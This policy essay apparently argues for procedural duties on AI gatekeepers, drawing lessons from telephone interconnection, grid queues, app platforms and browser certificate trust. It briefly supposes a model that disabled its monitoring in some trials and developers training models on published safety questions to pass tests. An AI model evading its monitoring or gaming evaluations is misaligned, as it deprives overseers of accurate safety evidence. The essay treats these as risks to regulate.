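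The FCC counted the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fit over a telephone's mouthpiece, as harmful to the telephone system because a speaker who sealed it against their face sounded quieter and somewhat distorted. It found no physical damage to the network. AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that the clumsy cup would leave more telephones off the hook, which the FCC thought "largely conjectural". In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), the D.C. Circuit disagreed that the cup harmed the system. The distortion affected only the two people on the line, and one of them had chosen to use the cup. AT&T accepted that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which might distort the voice even more. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

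The judgment distinguishes harm to other people from a drawback that users accept for themselves, and only harm to others gives a network's owner a safety reason to refuse. The court also thought the procedure unfair because AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a rival needed permission before it could start.

In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm, but AT&T wrote its new terms so that they still excluded customers' own communication systems. AT&T applied these terms to Texas inventor Thomas Carter's Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed the conversation to a two-way radio without any wired connection to the network. Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966.

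An FCC hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm and that AT&T could not ban it. The examiner would still have kept the general ban in case some other device did serious damage. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the commissioners struck down the whole ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Even if AT&T did not know that the Carterfone was harmless, it had no excuse, because it had barred the device without considering its effects. A ruling limited to the Carterfone would also have forced every other inventor to bring a separate case.

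AT&T argued that it needed complete control because it was responsible for the whole system. It also feared that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that AT&T could still block devices that actually caused harm, set reasonable standards, and revise those standards when it improved the network. Owners of outdated devices would have to adapt or stop using them.

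The Supreme Court of California later read the Carterfone decision as requiring proof of actual or at least probable harm, not just possible harm. That threshold is sensible for telephones, where most faults are small and a technician can unplug the device, but it would be a poor one for a product that could do irreversible damage on a large scale. For example, a 5% chance that a piece of software would cause a hospital network to fail falls short of probable harm, but it would be a good reason to refuse the software.

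### AT&T's protective box

AT&T had to replace the ban by November 1968. Its own review group thought it feasible to publish standards and certify devices that met them. AT&T instead required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective box that only AT&T could supply, install and maintain, at the customer's expense. Opponents told the FCC that the new terms again assumed harm in advance, because customers could not use their own dialling equipment even if it was harmless. The FCC let the terms take effect but said it was not approving them.

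AT&T had reasons for its choice that were not obviously selfish. It feared antitrust trouble if it judged its competitors' products, but an independent tester would have removed that concern. It also pointed out that a well-designed device could still do harm if badly installed, though rules on installation would have reduced that risk.

The box raised rivals' costs in much the way that Salop and Scheffman described. In a later antitrust case against AT&T, the government's evidence tended to show that the boxes were needlessly complicated, often late, and sometimes incompatible with the equipment they were meant to connect (summarised in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, 1981). Some customers took the requirement as a sign that outside equipment was unsafe. Other evidence suggested that AT&T withheld support for certification to "buy time" while it prepared for competition.

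According to *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, from History of Computer Communications, AT&T had nearly a hundred kinds of box by 1974, and customers were using about 1.16 million boxes by July 1978. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, left the market and sued. In *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), the Second Circuit upheld jury awards that totaled more than $90 million before being tripled. AT&T claimed the immunity that protects lobbying, but the court refused to extend it to terms that AT&T itself had chosen and filed.

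### What the evidence showed about harm

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the network needed protection. The Academy's panel included executives from AT&T, Bell Laboratories and computer companies. Its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. For example, a badly designed device could send dangerous voltages down the line, or signals strong enough to disturb other calls. The panel found that either the boxes or a properly enforced certification programme could prevent this. It found no technical reason to prefer either and left the choice to people concerned with economics and policy.

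AT&T was therefore right about the hazard, but this did not show that customers needed AT&T's box. A gatekeeper that proves a danger still has to show why a less restrictive precaution would not work.

There was little evidence of actual damage. AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on such damage in the years after 1968. In 1973 the national association of state regulators and 17 state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC said the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

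A count of faults means little without the number of devices and something to compare it with. If customers own 100,000 devices and report 1,500 faults, and AT&T has 150,000 faults among 10 million devices of its own, the fault rate is 1.5% for both.

The comparison had another weakness. Customers generally had to use AT&T's boxes in those years, so their fault records could not show what would happen without the boxes. But the FCC found in 1975 that various users had long connected competitors' equipment without a box, and that nobody had shown any resulting harm. According to *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), telephone companies also bought a substantial share of their own equipment from independent manufacturers, and sometimes required customers in remote or hazardous places to provide their own. If a gatekeeper buys equipment from outside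 manufacturers, it is hard to believe that equipment is dangerous because those manufacturers made it.

The judge in the government's case wrote that, on the evidence so far, AT&T had never found empirical support for its claim that its boxes were needed to prevent actual harm. AT&T had not presented its defence at that point, and the two sides settled in 1982 before a final judgment.

At least one outside device had a dangerous fault. Phonemate's answering machine ran on four batteries, which the FCC assumed could not harm the network. But the company had designed the machine badly, and it could cause harm under some conditions. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit that Phonemate would put inside every machine. The FCC was wrong to assume without testing that a small device was safe, but building in the circuit was still cheaper than putting a separate box in every customer's home.

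### A public test in place of the box

In October 1975 the FCC adopted the registration programme now known as Part 68. A manufacturer could have a model tested against public technical criteria and register it, and telephone companies then had to let customers plug it in. The companies' own new equipment had to meet the same criteria. Manufacturers could still sell unregistered equipment for use with AT&T's box.

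The criteria protect against four kinds of harm:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- faults in billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the user and the person on the other end of the call

The last item preserves the principle from the Hush-A-Phone case. A telephone with poor sound could still qualify, because the FCC left buyers to judge quality. *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (FCC, 2000) explains that the FCC based the original criteria largely on the telephone companies' internal standards. Rivals could now read requirements that had been known mainly to AT&T.

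Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (1999), a telephone company could still temporarily cut off a customer whose equipment was causing harm, without warning if necessary. It then had to notify the customer promptly, give them a chance to fix the problem, and tell them they could complain to the FCC.

AT&T's companies first estimated that the programme would cost them $300 million in its first year, then reduced the figure to $94 million after the FCC simplified the procedure. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in 1977. A dissenting judge objected that the FCC had not properly studied the effect on household bills, which telephone companies kept low with their profits on business equipment. State regulators had predicted that competition over equipment would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. That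 prediction is hard to check because AT&T's 1984 breakup also changed how companies recovered their costs.

By 2000, according to the FCC, many suppliers were selling basic telephones in a wide range of styles at "extremely low prices", and new products had appeared, including computer modems and more advanced telephones. Cheaper electronics would have lowered prices even without more competition, and the FCC did not try to separate the two effects. The evidence that opening the network let new manufacturers enter the market is stronger, because before 1968 an outside manufacturer could not lawfully sell a customer a telephone to plug into AT&T's network, however cheap the parts became.

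The criteria were slow to change because each revision required a formal rulemaking. Manufacturers of newer equipment, including equipment for fast internet access over telephone lines, had to ask for waivers. In 2000 the FCC proposed letting industry bodies write the criteria, with a right of appeal to the FCC, and adopted a version of the plan later that year. Letting industry write the criteria would have been a bad idea in 1975, when hardly anyone outside the telephone companies understood the subject and the incumbents would have dominated any industry committee.

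### Connecting a rival network

Part 68 dealt with equipment at the end of a telephone line. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the law at issue in *Trinko*, also requires established local telephone companies to connect with competing networks at any technically feasible point, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and with a connection at least as good as the one they give themselves.

The two companies first try to negotiate. If they fail, either can ask the state regulator to arbitrate, but only between the 135th and 160th day after the original request. The regulator must decide within nine months of that original request. The resulting agreements are public, so a later applicant can see what an earlier one got. Even nine months would be far too long for an AI model with a commercial life of a year, like the one in the earlier invented example.

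Under the FCC's rules implementing the Act, a telephone company that refuses a connection on safety grounds, claiming it would make the network unreliable, must give the state regulator clear and convincing evidence of specific and significant harm to reliability. Expense alone does not make a connection technically infeasible. If another company has already made a similar connection on a similar network, that is substantial evidence of feasibility.

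The burden of proof matters here because the telephone company knows its own network best. A newcomer would struggle to prove that equipment it had never seen could handle another connection. But a legal duty does not ensure prompt service, as the complaints about Verizon in *Trinko* showed. The FCC has since begun to reconsider some of the interconnection rules as telephone networks switch to internet technology. In an October 2025 notice, it called certain older rules "burdensome" and asked whether they keep modern networks from connecting efficiently (cited in FCC 2026).

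### Does compulsory access discourage investment?

The Supreme Court worried in *Trinko* that forced sharing would discourage investment. *"Open Access" to Monopoly Cable Platforms* (Katkin, 2001) reports that opponents of opening American cable networks to rival internet providers made the same argument. At the time, telephone companies had to share their lines with rivals, but cable companies did not. A simple comparison of the two industries would be misleading, though, because their networks differed in technology and cost.

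*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), by Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, is one of the best-known studies. It covers more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years, and compares changes in investment with an index of how strictly each country regulated access. Investment may also affect regulation, since regulators may open a network because its owner has just improved it. Grajek and Röller tried to allow for this in their statistical model.

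Grajek and Röller found that stricter access rules reduced both total industry investment and investment by individual companies. They also found that regulators granted more access when incumbents had invested more. A company that expects this has a reason to invest less, since it cannot rely on a regulator's promise to exempt a new network from access rules.

Customers care about more than investment. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) studied British broadband in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, using detailed local data on where rivals had begun to use the incumbent's lines. They found that the rivals' entry increased the number of people with broadband only in the early years, but continued to improve the quality of service after that. Competition from cable, which did not have to share its network, increased the number of people with broadband and improved quality.

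These results are compatible, because a rule that makes a company share an expensive network can lead it to build less while customers get better service from what already exists. Erik Hovenkamp's distinction between primary and secondary refusals suggests that the investment objection applies less to a rule like Part 68, which left AT&T's network monopoly alone, and hardly at all to a duty to test an applicant's product for a fee.

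### An equal place in a long queue

Electricity companies have a stronger safety argument than AT&T had. A new power station can overload a line, or increase the current during a fault beyond what the circuit breakers can handle. Engineers therefore study each proposed connection before they allow it.

In 1996 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued Order 888, which required owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power on the same terms as their own. In 2003 the commission's Order 2003 set standard procedures and a standard contract for connecting large generators. Grid operators generally studied projects in the order their developers applied. If a project pushed a line past its limit, its developer usually had to pay for much of the upgrade. When a developer withdrew because of the cost, engineers often had to redo the studies for projects further back in the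 queue.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tracks the queues. At the end of 2024 they contained about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage, compared with roughly 1,300 gigawatts of existing US power stations. The typical time from application to completion rose from less than two years for projects completed in 2008 to nearly five years for those completed in 2023. By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn roughly three quarters of the capacity they had applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, and only about 13% was operating.

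The completion rate was low partly because applications were fairly cheap, so some developers applied for several sites to find out which would be least expensive to connect. Other developers failed to get finance or local permission. The low rate therefore does not mean that grid operators blocked most good projects. The speculative applications also took up engineers' time and delayed the serious ones.

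The commission tried to fix this with another order, Order No. 2023, in July 2023. Grid operators must now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready to build. Developers must pay larger deposits, show that they control the land, and in many cases pay a penalty if they withdraw. Grid operators now face fines for late studies, whereas before they only had to make reasonable efforts to finish on time.

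The queues were about 12% shorter at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because many operators had only begun to apply it and some had paused new applications. Like a flat certification fee, larger deposits burden small developers most.

In Texas, whose main grid is largely outside the commission's control, the grid operator studies mainly the local connection and lets a generator start without waiting for every distant upgrade. If lines become overloaded, the operator orders generators to produce less. Because it can reduce a power station's output within minutes, control after connection replaces some of the study beforehand. Projects there have usually connected faster than elsewhere. Similarly, a gatekeeper that can quickly switch a product off has a weaker case for imposing a long wait.

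Requiring equal treatment does not add engineers or power lines. When a gatekeeper says it lacks capacity, an applicant can ask whether the gatekeeper's own projects wait as long and how many studies its staff complete each month. If the answers are satisfactory, the delay may not involve misconduct, and the applicant needs more capacity at the gatekeeper rather than a stricter neutrality rule.

### Opening smartphones without weakening them

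The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets rules for the largest technology platforms. Article 6(7) requires Apple and Google to let other companies' products work with their operating systems, free of charge, and use the same features as Apple's and Google's own products. The two companies may protect the integrity of their systems only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that they can justify. In *Android Auto*, by contrast, the applicant had to rely on general competition law.

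The European Commission issued two decisions about Apple in March 2025. One covers nine features that iPhones use with connected devices such as watches, headphones and televisions. For example, other companies' watches must be able to show an iPhone's notifications, and their headphones must pair as easily as Apple's. The other decision requires Apple to handle requests for access to further features with better technical documentation, more communication with applicants and a more predictable timetable.

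Apple challenged the decisions in the EU's General Court. It said that other companies could use the rules to get the contents of people's notifications and a history of the Wi-Fi networks they had joined, information that Apple did not see. This concern is reasonable, because a watch has to receive a message to display it, and a careless or dishonest manufacturer could copy the message to its own servers.

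Apple's own watch uses the features that other manufacturers want, so those features cannot be inherently too dangerous for a watch. Apple has to identify what makes another manufacturer's watch riskier, such as weaker encryption, and explain why requiring the manufacturer to fix that weakness would not be enough. Asking users for permission would also reduce the risk, though people often agree to such requests without reading them. Privacy law still applies to a manufacturer that misuses the data.

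A company can also comply with an equal-access rule by taking a feature away from everyone. Press reports in late 2025 said that Apple was switching off the automatic sharing of Wi-Fi networks between iPhones and Apple Watches in the EU. Apple's customers would lose a convenience, and its rivals would gain only the removal of Apple's advantage. Regulators can require equal treatment more easily than they can make a company keep offering a feature it would prefer to withdraw.

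In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. An assistant that can read the screen and act inside other apps could do much more damage than a watch that displays messages. Google may therefore have a better safety argument than Apple, but it would still have to explain which precautions make Gemini safe enough to have these powers. A rival that takes the same precautions should be able to qualify for the same access.

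### Who decides which websites to trust?

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their browsers will trust, and an authority they reject can hardly do business with public websites.

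Browser makers have good reason to be strict about which certificate authorities they trust. Most trusted authorities can issue a certificate for almost any website, so a failure at one of them endangers users everywhere. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created hundreds of false certificates. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. It had passed audits and held official accreditation in the Netherlands, so state approval had not been a reliable sign of security.

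The browser makers can also abuse their power. Google makes the most widely used browser and runs a certificate authority, so it helps decide whether competing authorities can operate. European certificate authorities complained that browsers had stopped prominently displaying the legal identity of a website's owner, which made their more expensive certificates less attractive. Google's researchers reported in 2019 that most users did not notice these displays or change their behaviour when they disappeared. That supports the decision to remove them, although Google was studying its own product.

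The EU's 2024 revision of its digital identity rules requires browsers to recognise certificates from issuers that a member state has approved, and to show users the identity information in them. Hundreds of security researchers had signed an open letter against an earlier version because they feared that a government could approve an issuer, use it to intercept web traffic, and prevent browsers from removing it. Supporters replied that the aim was to let people see who was behind a website, and that approved issuers would face regular audits and official supervision.

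The final law has a security exception that lets browser makers take precautions immediately if they have substantiated concerns about a breach involving particular certificates. They must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner in writing. The supervisor investigates and must ask the browser maker to end the precautions unless it withdraws the issuer's approved status.

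This procedure lets a browser maker act before damage spreads and requires it to give reasons afterwards, much as Part 68 did for telephone companies. But the exception refers to identified certificates, and a browser maker may have good reason to distrust an issuer after a series of smaller failures. The investigator may also be an agency of the government that approved the issuer and perhaps misused it. Someone independent of both the browser maker and that government would be a more convincing judge.

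An introductory passage in the law says that browser makers remain free to protect web security and encryption as they think best, which allows a narrower solution. A website can use one certificate, from an authority that browsers already trust, to secure the connection, and a second, state-approved certificate only to show who owns the site. A corrupt issuer of the second certificate could give a false name but could not use that certificate to let anyone intercept the traffic. The approved issuers would get the recognition the law promises them, and browser makers would still decide which authorities can secure connections, where a corrupt issuer could endanger everyone.

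## Which duties fit which gatekeeper

Telephone companies, power grids and browser makers ended up with different duties because refusals did different damage in each industry. AI gatekeepers differ from one another at least as much. It is reasonable to expect a certifier to answer every application within a month, but not to expect a developer to give every applicant a hacking model that soon.

### Nine duties and how they fail

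An applicant needs to know what it must prove, so the most basic duty is to publish the criteria. A gatekeeper can comply with criteria too vague to help applicants, such as "acceptable risk". Precise criteria, though, go out of date, especially if the gatekeeper has to consult everyone before changing them.

A duty to review all applicants stops a gatekeeper from ignoring an unpopular one. It doesn't add staff, though, and if applying is cheap, speculative applications can fill the queue, as they did for connections to American power grids. A deadline helps an applicant whose file has been left waiting, but an overworked reviewer can meet it by refusing the application or by asking for another document the day before.

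A duty to give reasons for a rejection and allow an appeal lets the applicant correct its own mistakes or the gatekeeper's. But the gatekeeper can fall back on stock phrases, and an appeal may last longer than the model is commercially viable.

Equal treatment is hard to enforce because no two models are identical, so a gatekeeper can nearly always point to some difference to justify treating them unequally. Separating certification from competition removes the main commercial motive for doing this. The AI Act largely requires such separation. As Langenbucher explains, a notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Separation would cost an AI developer much more, because it would have to stop selling either its models or the security products built on them. Separation also wouldn't prevent officials from favouring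 their friends.

Regulated fees prevent overcharging, but a certifier that can't raise its price may shorten its tests instead. A gatekeeper that recognises other bodies' certificates spares applicants a second fee and wait, but its approvals may become only as reliable as those of the most lenient body it recognises.

Finally, a public certifier of last resort could accept developers that every private certifier rejects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models even before developers use them internally.

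A public certifier can be independent of the industry without being independent of the president. In November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office. Such a centre might be no help to a developer that private verifiers had turned away for angering the president.

### Matching the duties to the gatekeepers

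In the table, "law" means a binding rule exists, even if it does not apply yet. "Proposed" means a bill or a published proposal contains the duty. "Inferred" means the case for the duty is based on experience in other industries.

| Duty | Government reviewer | Licensed verifier | Notified body | Developer restricting its model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Proposed | Proposed | Law in part | Proposed |
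| Review of all applicants | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Deadline for a decision | Proposed | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Reasons and appeal | Law in part | Proposed in part | Law | Inferred |
| Equal treatment | Law in part | Inferred | Law in part | Proposed |
| Regulated fees | Little use | Inferred | Law in part | Proposed |
| Separation from competitors | Inferred | Proposed | Law | Proposed |
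| Recognition of other certificates | Proposed | Inferred | Law | Inferred |
| Public certifier of last resort | Already public | Inferred | Inferred | Poor fit |

Notified bodies already have most of these duties. The main gaps are a duty to accept applicants and a deadline. Both would have helped medical device makers during their long wait, but neither would have been enough without more assessors.

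For licensed verifiers, the most urgent addition to the FRONTIER Act is a duty to accept clients. The Act could require any verifier with spare capacity to take clients in order of application, or by lottery if several apply at once. Congress should also suspend a developer's duty to hire a verifier while none has room. New verifiers could gain experience as subcontractors, since the July text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lets a verifier subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it.

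A government reviewer needs price regulation less than it needs rules that make favouritism visible. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls for public criteria, written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. The yearly figures would not prove favouritism, but a developer whose review took three times the average would know to ask why.

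Developers that restrict their own models should have to consider every serious application and treat similar applicants alike, but they shouldn't have to supply everyone who asks. Kembery and colleagues want them to publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing and withholding access. This would be a small burden for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish some of their rules. It would be unreasonable to impose it on every small company with an unreleased model, so the duty should apply only where a model gives its users a substantial advantage that they can't readily get elsewhere.

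### Published tests

A developer that knows the exact questions on a safety test can train its model to pass without making it safer. Factory inspections have a similar weakness if the manufacturer knows the date. Langenbucher writes that the EU's Court of Justice found that the rules that governed Poly Implant Prothèse's breast implants placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits. EU rules now require such visits, so the manufacturer knows the standard it must meet but not when someone will check.

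AI certifiers can do much the same by publishing the abilities they test, the passing score and some retired questions, while keeping the current questions secret. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption long worked this way. The government published the key lengths that triggered controls and kept its assessment methods classified.

A certifier can also use the published questions to detect cheating. Suppose a model handles 95% of 200 published questions safely, but only 70% of 200 hidden ones of the same difficulty. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so the developer has probably trained the model on the published questions, deliberately or not.

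If the questions are secret, a certifier could give harder ones to a developer it dislikes. It should therefore draw each applicant's questions at random from one pool and let an independent reviewer inspect the pool. Langenbucher also warns that publishing methods could make the industry settle on poor ones too early, but accepts that risk because opaque certificates are worse. Setting a date for replacing each test would reduce the risk.

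### What happens when time runs out

De Mooy wants a government review to end in the model's release if officials miss the deadline, unless they invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Officials could then no longer block a model by not answering. But some dangerous models would also be released because a reviewer was ill or the test equipment broke.

How much that matters depends on whether anyone can reverse the release. Suppose one overdue model in 1,000 would do $1 billion of damage that a completed review would have prevented. Releasing an overdue model then costs the public $1 million on average, twice what the small firm in the earlier invented example loses by waiting another month. If the developer could switch the model off after a tenth of the damage, the average cost would fall to $100,000, and release would be the better choice. These figures leave out users' gains from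 getting the model a month sooner, which could be large.

If the gatekeeper misses its review deadline, a reasonable compromise is to let a hosted model that has passed an initial screening launch to a limited number of identified users while the review continues. A missed deadline should never allow the release of downloadable weights or give strangers access to a hacking model. For those models, the gatekeeper could instead have to refund its fee, pass the file to another reviewer and report the delay publicly.

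The deadline should start once the application is complete, as it does for American rating agencies. Otherwise, developers could submit an incomplete application and wait for the deadline to pass. Officials also need limits, or they could renew a 45-day order indefinitely. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could not replace an expired provisional order with another one against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

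### Second opinions and lenient certifiers

Developers that sell in several countries would want gatekeepers to accept certificates from foreign or rival ones. Rasser wants an American review agency to work towards mutual recognition with allies. The danger is that developers will apply to one gatekeeper after another until one approves them.

Suppose every certifier passes 10% of unsafe models and rejects 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try five certifiers has a 41% chance of getting an unsafe model through. With two, the chance is 19%. But a second certifier also reduces the chance that a safe model is rejected from 10% to 1%. In practice, certifiers probably make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

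One second opinion therefore seems a fair compromise for most products, as long as the second certifier sees the first one's report and explains any disagreement. For a model that could do catastrophic damage, the extra nine percentage points would be too many, and both certifiers should have to approve it. The developer could still appeal either certifier's decision to an independent reviewer.

Certifiers can also recognise each other's measurements without accepting each other's verdicts. If a British laboratory has measured how often a model helps with a cyberattack, an American certifier could reuse the result and apply its own pass mark. That saves most of the work and leaves each country free to be stricter. Regulators would still need to repeat a random sample of tests and stop recognising laboratories whose results they can't reproduce.

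### Access that nobody can take back

An appeal can give a wrongly rejected developer another review, but it can't undo an attack by someone who should never have had the model. However, Kembery and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions can leave too few people making decisions about AI, so a duty is likely to do harm if it ignores either the risk of attack or this concentration of decision-making.

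A developer can limit what a new customer may do with a model, keep the model on its own servers and record how the customer uses it, then relax these limits if nothing goes wrong. Kembery and colleagues recommend testing how different forms of access change what a model can do and how easily users can defeat its safeguards. A developer that has run these tests can explain why it allows an applicant to scan code but not to fine-tune the model.

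While a rejected applicant appeals, the refusal should normally stand. To limit the damage from a mistaken refusal, the developer could offer to have an approved security firm use the model on the applicant's behalf. A hospital would then learn about the flaws in its systems without getting a tool it could use to attack someone else's. This would help a start-up less if it wants to build the model into a product, since an approved firm might be its competitor.

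If a developer can safely supply only a limited number of users, however well each one behaves, it should reserve places for hospitals and others whose failure would hurt the public, and choose among similar applicants by lottery. A lottery is crude, but a developer can't use it to reward its commercial partners. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access under the federal scheme in August, with no published criteria for choosing them.

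### A test for safety refusals

All these compromises allow some refusals, so applicants need a way to challenge the bad ones. A refusal on safety grounds should meet four conditions:

- The gatekeeper identifies a specific risk, including who could be hurt and how.
- An independent reviewer can examine the evidence, in secret if necessary.
- No less restrictive measure would reduce the risk enough.
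- The gatekeeper applies the same rule to its own products or, if it has none, to similar applicants it has approved.

The first three conditions follow the reasoning behind Part 68, which protected the telephone network without excluding outside equipment. The last comes mainly from the EU's approval criteria for gatekeepers that compete. The risk must be specific but need not be probable, and a vague reference to national security is not enough.

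The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come close to meeting these conditions. An order must describe with "reasonable particularity" what creates the risk and say what, if anything, the developer could do to remove it. It can restrict only particular users or uses. At a hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order. But the order need not compare the model with similar ones, so a developer could still find it hard to prove that officials had singled it out.

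The June export controls did worse. Rasser quotes Anthropic's statement that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". By Anthropic's account, then, the order failed the first condition when Anthropic received it, whether or not Amazon had found a serious flaw. An emergency may justify acting before writing everything down, but the gatekeeper should then have to meet the conditions within days.

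In an invented example, a company wants to build a restricted hacking model into a website scanner. Anyone with an email address could use the scanner and give the model instructions. The model's developer tries the product with 20 false identities and gets a working attack on someone else's website 14 times. The developer refuses access but offers to reconsider if the company checks that customers own the sites they scan. The company declines because the checks would put off customers.

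This refusal is justified. The risk is specific, an independent reviewer can repeat the 20 trials, and the developer has offered a less restrictive solution. The developer's own scanner also checks who owns a site. If the company later adds the checks and they work, the developer loses its reason for refusing.

Now suppose the same developer rejects a start-up that sells a code scanner to 30 banks. The developer cites "ecosystem security" and, when pressed, mentions that a thief stole one customer's password last year. The start-up has since given every user a physical security key. After two similar thefts involving its own scanner, the developer required keys but did not withdraw the model.

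A stolen password is a specific risk, and a reviewer can easily confirm that the theft happened. But security keys already deal with that risk, and the developer accepted them as sufficient for its own product, so the refusal fails the last two conditions. The reviewer should order the developer to supply the start-up on the terms it gives similar partners, including any limits on use.

A determined gatekeeper could still write a rule that its own product satisfies and most rivals' products don't. The reviewer therefore needs enough technical knowledge to ask what the rule adds to safety, and must not depend on the gatekeeper for money or future work. Anyone reviewing the government's refusals would also need a security clearance, which the government can withhold. Judges and members of Congress would be harder to exclude, although most would need technical advisers.

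### The small developer again

In the earlier invented example, the fee and a three-month wait cost the small firm 58% of its profit. With the tiered tariff's $0.2 million fee and a one-month wait, the firm would lose $0.7 million of a possible $6 million profit, or 12%. The certifier would still spend a month on the same tests and apply the same pass mark.

Equal treatment alone would not achieve this. Suppose the certifier reviews 30 small firms and 10 large ones a year, and only the small firms wait in the queue, for two months each. If all 40 firms shared those 60 months of waiting equally, each would queue for a month and a half before the month of testing. The small firm's total wait would fall only from three months to two and a half, and with the lower fee it would still lose 24% of its profit. Each large firm would lose an extra $75 million.

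Hiring more evaluators is far cheaper than sharing the delay equally among firms. On average, five models are waiting for review, and clearing them at $0.8 million each would cost about $4 million once. The certifier would then need some spare staff for busy months. The large firms would have good reason to contribute, since sharing the delay equally would cost them a combined $750 million a year. The main obstacle might be finding qualified evaluators at any salary.

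The small firm might not legally need a certificate. According to PolicyRisk, even the FRONTIER Act's lower tier covers only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But hospitals and banks could still demand a certificate.

### The case against access duties

Critics can object to any access duty on the grounds that new models are poorly understood. An experienced evaluator may notice something odd without being able to say what harm it could cause. A gatekeeper that had to defend every refusal would be tempted to let such a model through, and the fair procedure would not help anyone the model later hurt. Since one catastrophe could outweigh the lost profits of hundreds of developers, it might be better to let gatekeepers refuse whenever they are worried.

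The refusal test allows for some of this uncertainty. If a model disabled its monitoring in three of 50 trials and nobody knows why, the gatekeeper can cite those trials as evidence of a specific risk and hold the model while it investigates. To avoid making gatekeepers timid, the law could limit the remedy for an honest mistake to a fresh review by someone else, with no damages. Gatekeepers would still lose some appeals when their hunches were correct, and for the most dangerous models that risk justifies giving them the benefit of the doubt for longer.

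Another objection is that the duties might strengthen those who are already powerful. Large developers can afford the best lawyers for appeals, and an official who enforces neutrality gains another way to pressure companies. Short forms, public decisions and a right for applicants to bring their own complaints would reduce this risk but not remove it. This risk is a good reason to prefer a few simple duties to full utility regulation.

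**Competition.** If several certifiers want a developer's business, the developer can leave one that is slow or unfair, so nobody has to write rules about queues. This is a good solution where customers can choose freely, but a less convincing one when the law requires a certificate and qualified certifiers are scarce.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to a White House deadline for hiring auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the underlying accord as nonbinding. A company that can't find an auditor may be embarrassed, but the accord itself doesn't make that failure illegal. The case for forcing auditors to accept clients is therefore weaker here than under the FRONTIER Act, which would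 penalise the company.

Another option is to replace advance approval with liability, so that developers pay for the damage they cause. Developers would then decide when a model was ready, and no gatekeeper could hold them up. But a firm that earns $6 million a year can't pay for $1 billion of damage, and money can't repair every injury.

Making certifiers liable would leave them in place as gatekeepers and give them another reason to refuse. Courts can also disagree about what a certifier should have done. Langenbucher reports that after the breast implant scandal, Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct.

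Compulsory insurance would replace one gatekeeper with another, the insurer. Insurers would be most likely to refuse new developers with no record, so lawmakers would probably still have to add an access duty like the one for high-risk drivers.

Competition could later make some of these duties unnecessary. If the Government Accountability Office's yearly reports under the FRONTIER Act showed for several years that even unpopular developers could choose among verifiers with spare capacity, Congress could end the duty to accept clients and keep only the rules on independence and disclosure.
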